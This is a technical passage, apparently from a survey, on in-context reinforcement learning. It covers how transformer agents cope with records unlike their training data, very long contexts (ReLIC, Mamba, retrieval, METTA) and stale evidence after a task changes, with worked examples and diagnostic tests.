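In AD the two algorithms are the same, so $\mathcal R=1$ and only the factor $T^2$ remains, as in Ross and Bagnell's result. That factor is still large. In a test of 1,000 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the total reward can't exceed 1,000. Ignoring $c$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$, the bound is therefore informative only if the bracket is below 0.001, which requires more than a million training records for every unit of the logarithm.

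DPT learns to imitate posterior sampling, but its contexts may come from random play. Once a posterior sampler knows where the goal is, it makes one particular move at each step. A random player makes that move with probability 0.2, so the ratio between the two probabilities is 5 at each step and $5^{20}$, or about $10^{14}$, over a single 20-step episode. To keep the same bound, $n$ would have to grow by that factor. Lin, Bai and Mei note that a better context algorithm may help by reducing $\mathcal R$, although DPT does not need one to learn the right target. Wang, Pan and colleagues argue for changing the training data because this factor grows exponentially.

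The proof also assumes that training finds the most likely model in the class, that the training records are independent, that rewards lie between −1 and 1, and that the test tasks come from the training distribution. Independence can fail, as in XLand-100B, where the 32 histories per task come from a single training run. The proof gives an upper bound, so a real model may do far better than it guarantees, as the successful DPT models trained on random contexts do.

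### Optimal labels on many kinds of record

DPT trains on optimal labels, so it does not learn to copy the behaviour policy's faults. But random play never improves, whereas a working model's play does, so contexts from random play alone miss most of the stages that the model will pass through.

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, widened the mix when they trained OmniRL on the AnyMDP tasks. Their method, decoupled policy distillation, separates the policy that acts from the policy that supplies the answers:

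1. Sample a task and one of seven kinds of behaviour policy, which include an optimal player, a short-sighted greedy one, Q-learning and a learner that builds a model of the task.
2. Let that policy act, for 12,000 steps in the main dataset.
3. At every step, store the action that the optimal policy would have taken in that state.
4. Attach a tag to every recorded action that identifies the kind of policy that chose it.

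The model then learns to predict the optimal action at every step, given the tagged record so far:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\sum_t w_t\,\log p_\theta\!\left(a_t^\ast\mid h_{t-1},s_t\right)$$

The $w_t$ are weights on the steps. Whenever a weak policy reaches a bad state, the label shows how to recover, which an expert's own trajectory never does.

The two-button example shows why the tags should help. Suppose half the training records come from the demonstrator who knows the good button and half from a random player, without tags. After three failed presses on the left, the model's odds are about 2 to 1 in favour of the left. This is much better than 216 to 1, but the odds should favour the right. They don't because, without a tag, the presses could have come from either player. Tagging them as the random player's restores the correct odds of 8 to 27.

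OmniRL reserves an eighth tag, "Unk", for unknown policies, and this is the natural label for the model's own actions. The tag helps only if the model has learned not to rely too heavily on actions labeled with it. If "Unk" had marked that same half-and-half mixture in training, the odds would still be 2 to 1.

Wang, Shao and colleagues trained AD, AD^ε, DPT and two versions of OmniRL, one with tags and one without, on a smaller dataset of a billion steps. They tested each on 32 tasks from three starting points: an empty context, 100 episodes from an imperfect demonstrator, and 100 episodes from an optimal one. Both versions of OmniRL beat the other methods by a wide margin from all three starting points, and the version without tags did noticeably worse than the one with them.

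OmniRL's advantage over DPT may come from far more supervision rather than from the variety of its records, though. All methods trained for the same number of iterations, but a DPT example has one query state labeled with its optimal action, while an OmniRL example has a label for each of its 8,000 steps. Using DPT's training method on OmniRL's records, with the same number of labels as OmniRL, would separate the two explanations.

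Another test varies the author more sharply. OmniRL started with a record written by either an optimal or a random policy, on tasks of a kind absent from its training, and then continued with its own play:

| Task | Author of the starting record | Author's return | OmniRL, first 20 episodes | OmniRL, episodes 180 to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake (slippery) | Optimal | 77.8% | 70.1% | 77.3% |
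| Frozen Lake (slippery) | Random | 1.5% | 54.3% | 67.4% |
| Cliff walking | Optimal | −13 | −13 | −13 |
| Cliff walking | Random | −109.8 | −91 | −17 |
| Pendulum (discretised) | Optimal | −153.8 | −180 | −127 |
| Pendulum (discretised) | Random | −941.7 | −646 | −208 |
| Dark room, 10 by 10 | Optimal | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Dark room, 10 by 10 | Random | −15.07 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

A model that copied its context would have scored about 1.5% on Frozen Lake after the random record, but OmniRL scored 54.3%, so it evidently used the outcomes in the record instead of copying the actions. After 180 episodes of OmniRL's own play, the randomly started runs had nearly caught up in the dark room and on the cliff, but they were still 10 points behind on Frozen Lake and well behind on the pendulum. The weak record may have had a lasting effect, or OmniRL may learn slowly on those tasks. We would need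 matching results from an empty start to know which.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a value-based method that penalizes unrecorded actions, is a useful comparison because it learns by updating its weights. When learning from the random records, OmniRL did better than CQL in the first 20 episodes on all four tasks, but CQL was slightly ahead on all of them by the end.

The method requires knowing the best action in every state. Wang, Shao and colleagues could compute it because their simulator stores every transition probability and reward, and their tasks have at most 128 states and five actions. The seven policies are fixed before training starts and none of them is the model, so the method makes the model's own records less unlike the training data but doesn't include them in it.

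### Training on the model's own records

Wang, Pan and colleagues include records generated by the model itself in its training data. They study problems in which actions don't affect later states, such as bandits, pricing and deciding how much stock to order, so the optimal action is easy to compute. In their experiments, training ran for 130 rounds, and the first 50 used only records generated by the behaviour policy $f$. In each later round, a third of the records came from $f$ and the rest from the current model, and all of them were labelled with optimal actions.

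They report that this worked better than using $f$ for all 130 rounds. They also found that the model's records kept shifting as its weights changed, so recent records deserve more emphasis than old ones. They kept the third from $f$ because it is quicker to generate.

Lin, Bai and Mei's ratio helps explain why a mixture can be enough. If the imitated algorithm generated a share $q$ of the training records, no record can be more than $1/q$ times as likely under that algorithm as in the training data, so $\mathcal R\le 1/q$. With a share of two thirds, $\mathcal R$ is at most 1.5, compared with $10^{14}$ for random play over one dark-room episode. This is the ideal case, because the model's own records resemble those of the imitated algorithm only once the model is nearly trained.

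ASTEROID, which pairs the model's failures with a full expert episode, applies the same principle to tasks where actions do have lasting effects.

Dong, Hsu and colleagues propose In-Context Adversarial Adaptation (ICAA) in the 2025 workshop paper *Efficiently Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Generalization and Adaptation*. ICAA adapts a pretrained model to new variants of a task without needing optimal labels. The model plays a series of episodes in each variant. The early episodes become contexts, and later episodes with higher returns supply the actions to predict. The model trains on these examples together with the original data, and the cycle repeats.

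This is close to AD with the model as its own source algorithm, and it has a similar weakness. If the model does not improve within a series, the series contains no better episodes to learn from. If it always misses the same goal, it can't learn to reach that goal from its own records. ICAA therefore suits a model that already learns in context on the original tasks but needs to be more robust, not one that has collapsed into a fixed policy.

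### Estimating values instead of copying actions

When the training actions are weak and nobody can supply better ones, the model can learn the value of actions. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (Lin, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) does this with QTPT, a method that trains a transformer on an objective much like the DQN objective of Tarasov and colleagues. The value QTPT estimates for an action depends on the whole record so far as well as the current state. An action that only reveals useful information can therefore get a high value, because the record that follows it is worth more.

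Lin, Xiong and colleagues compared QTPT with the same kind of transformer trained to predict the recorded actions. They report strong gains for QTPT on random data across three types of network. But the baseline was imitating bad actions, so the result doesn't show that QTPT would beat DPT, which also takes random contexts but learns from optimal labels.

Does the change of objective also protect the model from its own records? Their analysis suggests only in part. For general tasks, the bound on the model's shortfall contains a term of order

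$$\sqrt{L}\;T^2\,n^{-1/4},$$

where $L$ is the reciprocal of the lower limit on how often the behaviour policy produces the records and actions that the guarantee covers. The quality of the actions does not enter $L$, so a random policy is not at a disadvantage for playing badly. But a random player with five moves produces any particular sequence of 20 moves with probability $5^{-20}$, so covering even one record of that length makes $L$ at least $10^{14}$. That is the same figure as $\mathcal R$ in the dark-room example. The square of $T$ is back as well, and the power of $n$ means that halving this term takes 16 times as many training records.

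QTPT thus addresses weak labels but not missing records. If the model writes a record that the data never covered, its value estimates there can be wrong. Lin, Xiong and colleagues measured how much their model overrates actions that the data don't support, but their objective has no explicit penalty for this. In live use, the model tries the actions it overrates and their disappointing rewards enter its context, which protects it somewhat, but only if it responds to those rewards.

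### False rewards and interference

So far the records have been accurate, even when the play in them was poor, but a faulty sensor or a logging error can make a record false. Suppose a dark-room model is trained on perfectly reliable rewards, and then one cell gives a reward by mistake during a test. In training, only the goal cell ever gave a reward, so an ideal learner would be certain that it had found the goal. When it goes back and gets nothing, its context contains a record that no training task could have produced, and nothing in training determines what the network does next.

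Now suppose that 1% of the rewards in training were flipped. Before the false reward, the odds that the goal is in the cell are 1 to 79. The reward is 99 times as likely if the goal is there, so the odds rise to 99 to 79 and the agent goes back to check. A second visit without a reward divides the odds by 99, returning them to 1 to 79, and the agent resumes its search after losing a few steps. Training with slightly corrupted rewards therefore helps the agent recover from a false reward, but it also leads to some extra checking when rewards are reliable.

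The flipped-reward experiments on language models don't test this kind of recovery, since a model that ignores rewards would look robust to false ones. A fair test corrupts a small share of the rewards and measures how many episodes the model takes to return to its earlier performance, on tasks where the swapped-record control has already shown that the model uses its context.

Dong, Hsu and colleagues tested another kind of disturbance, an adversary that interferes with the agent's moves. The agent's record might show that it chose to move right but stepped left. Their method, In-Context Adversarial Generalization (ICAG), pairs each training task with several adversaries, treats each pairing as a separate task and labels it with the action that is optimal against that adversary. The model can then use its record to infer what kind of interference it faces.

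ICAG earned the highest average returns over ten runs on unseen dark-room goals when the interference was more frequent than in training or followed an unfamiliar pattern. Both ICAG and ICAA also outperformed the baselines, which included DPT, when the researchers supplied a random or an expert record. These results come from a small grid. They concern false consequences, so they do not show how either method handles false rewards.

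A record can also be accurate but about the wrong task. Lin, Xiong and colleagues describe two tasks with identical observations but opposite rewarding actions. If someone pools unlabeled episodes from both, the agent can't tell from the record which task it faces now. Anyone who fills a context from stored logs should check that all the episodes come from the same task.

### Replaying the source algorithm's record

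A tester can measure the mismatch directly by giving the model the kind of record it had in training and comparing the result with its ordinary performance. For an AD model, the procedure is:

1. Run the source algorithm on a held-out task and save its learning history, thinned in the same way as the training data.
2. For each episode $k$, fill the model's context with the source algorithm's latest episodes before $k$, let the model play one episode and note its return.
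3. Run the model on the same task from a cold start, with only its own record, and note its return in each episode.
4. Plot both curves beside the source algorithm's own.

For a DPT model, the replayed records come from the behaviour policy that generated its training contexts. This requires no retraining, and XLand-100B already contains suitable histories for models trained on it. However, those histories come from training tasks, so they can reveal a mismatch but can't show how the model handles a new task.

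| Return with the replayed record | Return with the model's own record | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises about as fast | Little or no mismatch | None needed |
| Rises | Stays flat or falls | The model's own records mislead it, lack evidence, or give it nothing good to copy | Tell these three apart |
| Stays flat | Stays flat | The model ignores its context, or the histories improve too slowly | Check for fixed-policy collapse |

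In the second row, a model that only copies looks the same as one that suffers from a mismatch, because the copying model's return depends on the quality of the record it receives. The earlier test with weak episodes in the context distinguishes the two.

In the dark room, it is easy to check whether the model lacked evidence. If its first five episodes crossed 70 of the 80 possible cells without a reward, only ten cells could still hold the reward, and a model that used its record well would search those next. If the model goes back over the 70 instead, it is misreading its record, and training on such records is the right fix. If the five episodes crossed only 15 different cells, the model explored poorly.

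The gap between the curves can also arise within an episode or between episodes. To find out which, the tester measures how often the model picks the optimal action in three settings. In the first, the source algorithm chooses every action and the model only predicts the optimal one at each step, which corresponds to $L_f$. In the second, the model plays one episode after a replayed record. In the third, it plays the whole test by itself, which corresponds to $L$. If the model picks the optimal action 95% of the time in the first setting, 93% in the second and 60% in the third, it handles its own mistakes within an episode but fails when its past episodes accumulate in the context. If the rates are 95%, 60% and 58%, the problem starts within a single episode, so clearing the context between episodes would not help.

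Another run shows how long a failed episode lowers the model's return. The tester takes a replayed record on which the model plays well, replaces one episode with one of the model's own failed episodes, and lets the model continue for ten episodes. If the return recovers by the second episode, the model is close to the case that lost 10% of its steps. If the return stays low until the failed episode leaves the context window, the model is close to the case that lost 90%.

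## Running longer than the context window

Once a failed episode leaves the context window, it can no longer mislead the model, but useful episodes drop out too. Suppose a model reads 4,096 transitions, as Vintix II does, and each episode lasts 100 steps. The first four transitions of episode 1 drop out as episode 41 ends, and the rest are gone by the end of episode 42. If the agent learned something only in episode 1, that information is no longer in its input, and the frozen weights never stored it.

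Losing old evidence from the context window often does no harm, because the agent's own behaviour produces it again. An agent that found the goal of a dark room in episode 1 goes back to it in every later episode, so the window always contains a reward. A high return in episode 500 therefore doesn't show that the model can use old evidence.

However, the agent does not repeat its failures to keep them in the window, so it eventually loses the record of them and may try them again. Suppose one of 100 doors hides a reward and the agent can try one door per episode. If it remembers every failure, it needs 50.5 episodes on average. If its window holds only the last 40 episodes and it picks at random among the doors not shown there, it needs about 68. With no memory, it needs 100.

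An agent that tries the doors in a fixed order again needs 50.5 episodes on average, even with a window of a single episode, because it can work out the next door from its latest attempt. But training on 40 episodes per task doesn't favor a fixed order, because all orders that avoid repeats work equally well as long as every failure stays in the window.

Run and Ding describe the context as the output of a packing step,

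$$C_t=\mathrm{pack}_B(\tau_{1:k},\,d_{1:\ell},\,q_{1:m},\,z_t),$$

where $B$ is the budget, $\tau$ stands for past trajectories, $d$ for demonstrations, $q$ for retrieved memories or summaries and $z$ for other hints. Keeping the latest $B$ transitions is the simplest way to pack. Other methods enlarge the budget, compress the record or select from it.

### Dropped, unused or too long delayed

A model may stop improving in a long test because the evidence has left the window, or because the evidence is still there but doesn't influence the model's actions. The model may also never have learned to collect the evidence, because the reward for doing so came too late in training.

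Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, give definitions that separate remembering from learning across a delay. The memory length of a policy is the smallest $n$ for which its actions depend only on the last $n$ observations and actions. The credit-assignment length is the number of steps before the best action starts to pay off:

$$c(h;\pi)=\min\big\{n:\ \exists\,a^\ast\in A^\ast\ \text{with}\ G^\pi_n(h,a^\ast)>G^\pi_n(h,a')\ \text{for all } a'\notin A^\ast\big\}$$

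Here $h$ is the history, $A^\ast$ is the set of best actions and $G^\pi_n$ is the expected reward over the next $n$ steps.

Suppose a sign in the dark room shows where the goal is, and the sign is two steps from the start and 12 from the goal. An agent that reads the sign reaches the goal at step 14. Until then, it has earned no more reward than an agent that ignored the sign, so the credit-assignment length is 14. If the sign were visible from the start, the agent would still have to remember it but would not have to learn that walking to a sign is worthwhile.

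Ni and colleagues tested this contrast in two mazes, each a corridor with a fork at the far end. In the Passive T-Maze, the agent sees at the start which way to turn, and each correct move is rewarded immediately. In the Active T-Maze, it must first go and find out which way to turn, and it is rewarded for doing so only at the end. Transformers learned to use an observation from 1,500 steps earlier, but they did not improve learning across long delays. Ni and colleagues also estimated both lengths for existing benchmarks and found that many mix the two demands, so it is unclear which one causes a failure.

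The delay matters most for models trained on reward. AD and DPT have a target action at every step, so a late reward does not weaken their training signal. But they can still learn to ignore the sign if the source algorithm or the expert never reads it.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence has left the window | Copy the lost episode back in, in place of an uninformative one | The return recovers |
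| The evidence is in the window but the model does not use it | Keep the window full and move the informative episode from the oldest position to the newest | The return depends on the position, or stays low in every position |
| The reward came too late to learn from | Put the information itself in the record, then retrain with a shorter delay | The model acts on the information but collects it only after the retraining |

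A sweep combines the first two tests. The tester puts one successful episode in the context, adds a growing number of uninformative episodes after it, and plots the return against that number. With 100-step episodes and a 4,096-step window, the return of a model that uses its whole window should stay level until about 40 episodes follow the useful one, then fall sharply. If the return starts to decline after only ten, the model is making poor use of evidence still in its window. If the return is low even with no added episodes, the earlier checks for fixed-policy collapse are needed.

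### Longer attention windows

The direct remedy is a longer window. In *ReLIC*, Elawady, Chhablani and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer by reinforcement learning to use up to 64,000 steps of its own experience. In their task, a simulated robot in an unfamiliar house has to find one small object after another using a head camera. Each search is an episode of at most 500 steps that starts at a random place. The objects lie in random places too, so the robot cannot guess where a bowl might be and has to remember where it saw one.

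Standard attention compares every step with every earlier one, so a record of 64,000 steps needs about 244 times as many comparisons as one of 4,096.

Long contexts also increase the number of simulator steps needed for training. PPO normally collects a stretch of play and then updates the weights once. With a 4,096-step context and 32 parallel simulators, each update uses about 131,000 steps, so the roughly 50,000 updates that navigation agents of this kind need would take more than 6 billion steps. Elawady and colleagues therefore update the weights every 256 steps within the stretch. Each of these partial updates computes the loss on only the newest 256 steps, while the model reads everything since the stretch began. One full update at the end covers all 4,096 steps.

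They also changed the attention layers. Attention weights always sum to 1, so a layer has to draw on something in the record even when nothing there is relevant. The remedy, which they call Sink-KV, adds a learned entry to the list:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K_s;K]^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)[V_s;V]$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the usual queries, keys and values, and $K_s$ and $V_s$ are the key and value of the added entry. In the main model $V_s$ is zero, so any weight on that entry contributes nothing. If 4,096 irrelevant steps each have a score of 0 and the added entry has a score of 12, the irrelevant steps together receive 2.5% of the weight.

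In smaller houses, the model with this change succeeded in 90% of searches after 200 million training steps, while the model without it succeeded in fewer than 40%. Without partial updates, success in the first episode was 40 points lower, and success rose by only 5 points over the test instead of 25.

The main comparison used a context of 4,096 steps in training and about 8,000 in testing, and the test houses did not appear in training. ReLIC's success rate rose from 23% to 43% over 15 episodes. A transformer that could read only the current episode stayed at about 22%. The full model also stayed at about 22% when Elawady and colleagues blocked its attention to earlier episodes, which is good evidence that the improvement came from using those episodes. RL² and Transformer-XL, which carries a compressed memory forward, started at about 10% and did not improve.

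Those last two failures are weaker evidence about compressed memory than they seem. The Transformer-XL agent could use only about the last 1,000 steps, and the version with a larger memory was unstable in training. The RL² agent learned from stretches of 256 steps, shorter than a single long episode, so training probably did little to teach it to store what it would need several episodes later.

ReLIC also ran with contexts longer than those it was trained on. With a 32,000-step context, a model trained with 4,096 steps kept its success rate above 50% after 20 episodes and exceeded 55% after 80. Another model, trained with the full 64,000 steps, improved over 175 episodes.

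This experiment tests memory with little delay in reward. The agent earned a reward for every step that brought it closer to the object, and its discount factor of 0.99 left it almost no incentive to explore for the sake of later searches. It saw the rest of the house incidentally while looking for the current object, so the results do not show that a longer window would help an agent that must give up reward now to learn something useful for later.

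Training for a billion steps with the 4,096-step context took 12 days on four GPUs. Models trained for 52 million and 157 million steps kept a constant success rate within a test, and only longer training produced a rising one. Elawady and colleagues add that the training houses must be varied enough to prevent memorisation.

### Memories of a fixed size

A recurrent model has no window edge, because it folds each new transition into a state of fixed size. Mamba, a recent model of this kind, builds on the state-space equations

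$$h_k=A\,h_{k-1}+B\,x_k,\qquad y_k=C\,h_k ,$$

where $x_k$ is the input, $h_k$ the state and $y_k$ the output. The work per step stays the same however long the record grows. The price is that old inputs fade. If one component of the state keeps 99.9% of its value at each step, then after 4,096 steps only 1.7% of a given input is left in it. Mamba lets the input control the update, so it can preserve a reward and let uneventful steps fade, but it has to learn which inputs deserve this.

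Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, trained AD with Mamba and with a transformer of similar size in four simulated robot environments with hidden goals. To shorten the input, they packed each transition into one token instead of three. They trained each method three times and tested it on ten unseen tasks per environment, running all experiments on one consumer graphics card.

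Mamba ended ahead in all four tasks. The margin was small for an arm reaching to a point and for a two-legged "cheetah" that must run at an unknown speed. It was larger for an arm pushing an object and for a four-legged robot that must run in an unknown direction. Each curve shows the context length that worked best for that model on the validation tasks, which makes both models look better.

The effect of context length varied more than the ranking of the models:

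| Task | Shorter contexts | Full thinned history |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, unknown speed | Level off after the first attempt | The only setting that learned |
| Four-legged robot, unknown direction | Some improvement | Best |
| Pushing an object | Close to solved from the first episode | Slightly better |
| Reaching a point | Best | Slower to improve |

Beaussant and Mounsif suggest that harder tasks need longer contexts. But in the cheetah result, the longer training context may have taught AD to improve by showing it more of the source algorithm's improvement. In that case, the model may not have needed the old evidence at test time. Training on full histories and then clearing the state every few episodes during the test would distinguish these explanations.

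The pushing task is a poor test of memory because a model that nearly solves it in the first episode hardly needs a record of earlier episodes.

Linear attention is another fixed-size memory. It stores each key $k_t$ and value $v_t$ in one matrix and reads the matrix with a query $q_t$:

$$M_t=M_{t-1}+v_t\,\phi(k_t)^\top,\qquad y_t=\frac{M_t\,\phi(q_t)}{\sum_{i\le t}\phi(k_i)^\top\phi(q_t)}$$

The function $\phi$ turns each key and query into a list of numbers. If each list has 64 numbers, the matrix can keep at most 64 associations fully separate. Beyond that, reading one also retrieves parts of others. Full attention avoids this by keeping every key and value, so its memory grows with the record. Models with fixed-size memories have nonetheless been trained on very long sequences, such as the 512,000 steps reported for OmniRL.

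### Retrieving past experience

Retrieval keeps the record outside the model and brings back only the parts that seem useful. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer*, by Schmied, Paischer and colleagues (2024), introduced a model called RA-DT that works as follows at test time:

1. The store begins empty. After each episode, the system cuts the episode into short pieces and saves them.
2. Each piece has a key, which is a numerical summary of a short stretch of play. The saved piece also includes the steps that came after that stretch.
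3. At each step, the system summarises the model's recent play and looks for the most similar keys.
4. It re-ranks the matches by adding a score for the total return of the episode each piece came from, and passes the best ones to the transformer.

If similarity and return are both scaled from 0 to 1 and weighted equally, a 0.6 match from the best episode scores 1.6 and ranks above a perfect match from a failed episode, which scores 1.0.

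RA-DT read 50 transitions of its own recent play, while AD and DPT read two whole episodes (200 to 2,000 steps). RA-DT beat both over 40 episodes on unseen goals in dark rooms of 100, 400 and 800 cells, but it scored close to the best possible only in the smallest room. In mazes, only RA-DT improved over 30 episodes, though it earned less on new mazes (about 0.4) than on those from training (about 0.65).

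RA-DT had an advantage in this comparison because its store covered all earlier episodes, while AD and DPT could reach back only two, the minimum AD needs to learn near-optimally. A better control is the ablation that trained RA-DT with random pieces from the same task instead of retrieved ones. The model did worse, so the choice of pieces mattered, not only access to them.

Retrieval did not produce learning on more complex tasks. Schmied and colleagues tested held-out tasks from Meta-World, from a second robot benchmark and from a set of video games. RA-DT had higher average scores than the baselines, but no method improved from one episode to the next. Judged by its adaptation curve, RA-DT had a better fixed policy on these tasks. Schmied and colleagues think training on more varied tasks may be necessary, and they also blame the objective of predicting recorded actions.

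Retrieval made training almost seven times faster in the largest room because the model's own input was short. The system acted slightly more slowly than the baselines when it searched at every step, and about as fast when it searched less often. The store keeps growing as the record gets longer.

Retrieval also loses information. The retrieved pieces arrive without the order of the episodes they came from, so the model may not be able to tell an old attempt from a new one. The return score favours successes, which can push out evidence about where the agent has failed. The system saves an episode only once it ends, so during an 800-step episode, everything older than 50 steps is in neither the input nor the store.

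### Updating a memory during the test

METTA, the October 2026 method already described for sparse rewards, handles long records with a memory layer that learns during the test. At every step, the layer turns its input into a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$, takes one gradient step towards predicting the value from the key, and reads the result with the query:

$$M_t=M_{t-1}-\eta_t\,\nabla_M\,\tfrac12\big\|f_M(k_t)-v_t\big\|^2,\qquad y_t=f_{M_t}(q_t)$$

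If the memory is a single number starting at 0, with $k=1$, $v=0.8$ and $\eta=0.5$, the first update takes it to 0.4, and repeating the same input takes it to 0.6. The better the memory already predicts an input, the less that input changes it.

At the end of an episode, Najar and colleagues keep the layer's last output as a summary of the episode and discard the memory weights. In later episodes the policy attends to these summaries. They also tried a running average,

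$$c_e=\tfrac12\,c_{e-1}+\tfrac12\,\bar h_e ,$$

where $\bar h_e$ is the summary of episode $e$. This needs only one stored vector, but after ten episodes the summary of the first has a weight of $0.5^9$, or about 0.2%. The evidence has all but vanished even though no window has overflowed. Attention to separate summaries avoids this, and it gave the best overall results.

The PointMaze test uses a 7 by 7 maze with ten episodes of up to 500 steps each. The goal is at least ten steps from the start by the shortest path, and reaching it ends the episode. There were 100 training tasks and 24 test tasks. Najar and colleagues compared how the agents explored with how two transformers did. The transformers were TrMRL, which attends to individual steps of the record, and ECET, which attends within episodes and then across them.

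| Agent | Share of the maze visited | Overlap between consecutive episodes | Steps until success or time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METTA | 0.447 | 0.792 | 194.8 |
| TrMRL | 0.330 | 1.000 | 373.4 |
| ECET | 0.250 | 0.935 | 427.3 |

The overlap is the number of cells visited in both episodes divided by the number visited in either. TrMRL's overlap of 1.000 means it entered exactly the same cells every time, as a fixed policy would. METTA's lower overlap is harder to interpret, because an agent that has found the goal should repeat its route, which raises the overlap. The useful figure would be the overlap before the first success.

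The rival agents ran with the default settings from their own code, so some of the gap may come from tuning. Changes to METTA itself give cleaner evidence. When Najar and colleagues switched off the memory updates, success on the test mazes fell sharply. Without the episode summaries, success stayed near zero for about the first half-million training steps, by which time the versions with summaries had begun to improve. Replacing the updating memory with Mamba or an ordinary recurrent network also lowered success, although linear attention came close to matching the original memory late in training.

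On a robot task with a hidden target, the updates already helped in the first episode, before any summary existed. On ML10, where the agent can see the target, the updates made little difference. The gains therefore come partly from better use of the current episode, not only from longer memory.

A full PointMaze test lasts 5,000 steps, which is short compared with ReLIC's 64,000. The main argument for METTA at this length is that it needs less computation. Full attention over 5,000 steps makes about 12.5 million comparisons, whereas METTA performs 5,000 memory updates and looks up 22,500 summaries. In Najar and colleagues' measurements, METTA took 2.2 milliseconds per step at any length. TrMRL took 0.6 milliseconds with 5 steps of context and 9.2 with 500, so METTA is slower when the context is short. ECET took 105 milliseconds per step with 25 episodes of 500 steps.

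| Approach | What it costs | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention (ReLIC) | Comparisons grow with the square of the record | Nothing until the window is full, then the oldest steps |
| Mamba and linear attention | Constant work per step | Detail that the fixed-size state cannot hold |
| Retrieval (RA-DT) | A search while acting, and a store that grows with the record | The order of episodes, and any piece the search does not select |
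| Updated memory with summaries (METTA) | One gradient step per action, and one look-up per past episode | Everything about an episode except its summary |

### Length or content

Return may rise with context length only because a longer context usually contains more useful events. *From Memories to Maps* separates the two effects by plotting return against the number of rewards in the context as well as its length. In a 5 by 5 grid, a DPT-style transformer was close to the best possible return after seeing one reward, and further rewards added little.

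Averaging over many runs can hide a sudden jump in performance. Suppose each stretch of 100 steps has a 50% chance of containing a reward, and a model's return is 0 until it sees one and 1 afterwards. The average return is then 0.5 with 100 steps of context and 0.94 with 400. The average rises smoothly with context length, even though each run that improves does so in a single jump.

Other results also suggest that the context's content matters more than its length. When Elawady and colleagues filled ReLIC's context with 16 demonstrations of the shortest path to various objects, its success rate was 5 points higher than after 16 episodes of its own exploration. In the partner benchmark, the curves stayed flat when the context was extended to 10,000 transitions, presumably because the models learned nothing about their partners from the extra steps. ReLIC gained only a few points between episodes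 20 and 80, which makes sense because an agent in a house with about 22 objects soon has little left to discover.

Context length can still matter when the evidence consists of failures, as with the 100 doors, because no single episode contains the answer. It also matters when the agent cannot know in advance which detail it will need, as in the houses.

A tester can check which case applies before lengthening the window. At context lengths of 1,000 and 4,000 transitions, the tester includes either one or four successful episodes and fills the rest with failed episodes that repeat the same route. If return rises with the number of successes, better exploration or retrieval will help more than a longer window. If return falls as the padding grows, the model has trouble finding evidence already in its context, and a longer window may make things worse. The tester can then replace the padding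 with failed episodes that try different routes, to see whether varied failures help. If return now rises with length, the longer window is worth using.

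## When the task changes while old evidence stays in the context

A longer window helps only while the old record still describes the task. Suppose an agent has pulled arm A of a two-armed bandit 200 times and received 160 rewards, an average of 0.8, while a few early pulls of arm B averaged 0.2. Then the arms swap their payout rates and nobody tells the agent. After $n$ more pulls of A, the expected average over its whole record is

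$$\frac{160+0.2\,n}{200+n}.$$

This average reaches 0.5 at $n=200$, so the agent needs as many pulls at the new rate as it had made at the old one. It loses an average of 0.6 rewards per pull, or 120 in total. A learner that uses only the last 20 pulls has an average of $0.8-0.03n$, which reaches 0.5 after 10 pulls, so it loses only 6 rewards.

Even 200 pulls is optimistic, because it assumes that the agent gives up on A when its average falls to 0.5. An agent that compares A with its record of B switches only when A's average falls below 0.2, which the expected average never does. The record of B is out of date, but the agent has stopped pulling B and so gets no new data to correct it. If B had improved to 0.95 while A stayed at 0.8, the agent would have seen no sign of a change. To notice such a change, the agent has to pull the arm that looks worse occasionally.

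Shorter windows react to the swap sooner but give more false alarms. A window of 5 pulls reacts after 3 pulls, but 6% of such windows average below 0.5 while A's mean reward is still 0.8. Only about 1 in 1,800 windows of 20 pulls does so.

### Why a well-trained model can be slow

The slow learner may be behaving exactly as it was trained to. Suppose an ideal learner was trained only on bandits with one arm at 0.8 and the other at 0.2, with no swaps. Each reward from A multiplies the odds that A is the good arm by 4, and each failure divides them by 4. The first 200 pulls contain 120 more rewards than failures on average, so the odds reach $4^{120}$ to 1. After the swap, failures outnumber rewards by 0.6 per pull on average, so the odds take about another 200 pulls to return to even.

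DPT aims to approximate this ideal learner. Because no training task contained a swap, the learner assigns a swap zero weight, and no evidence can raise that weight, as with button C in the earlier example.

If the training bandits had a 1 in 1,000 chance of swapping at every pull, the odds against a swap would level off at a few thousand to 1, however long A had often given rewards. Five or six more failures than rewards would reverse those odds, which takes about ten pulls. The learner would adapt roughly as quickly as the 20-pull window, without anyone having to choose a window length.

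### Which part of the record goes stale

A task change rarely makes all the old evidence wrong. If the goal in a dark room moves, the context gives the wrong location for the reward but still shows correctly what each action does. If the actions are renumbered, so that the one for "right" now moves the agent up, the context still shows where the goal is, but the agent can't get there by repeating its old actions. In both cases, clearing the context would discard information that is still correct.

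Run and Ding therefore define the validity of a piece of context by its effect on decisions and not by its age. The value of a piece $c$ at time $t$ is

$$\nu_t(c)=\mathbb{E}\big[Q_t(s_t,a_t\mid C_t)-Q_t(s_t,a_t\mid C_t\setminus\{c\})\big],$$

the expected future reward with the piece in the context minus the expected future reward without it. A negative value means that the agent would do better without the piece. A tester with a simulator can estimate it by deleting one episode from the record and running the model again from the same point.

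### Four failures and how to provoke them

Run and Ding list several ways in which stale context does harm. Four of them matter most for the memory methods described so far:

| Failure | Cause | Symptom | Diagnostic run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context inertia | A long old record outweighs the new evidence | The new rewards arrive, but behaviour changes late | Hold the evidence from after the change fixed and vary the length of the old record |
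| Over-forgetting | The agent drops evidence that later becomes true again | Good recovery from the first change, slow recovery when the old task returns | Run task 1, then task 2, then task 1 again, and compare with a run that keeps the first record |
| Retrieval contamination | The search returns similar-looking episodes from the old task | Retrieval helps on a fixed task and hurts after a change | Compare normal retrieval with retrieval limited to the current task, and with the same number of random pieces |
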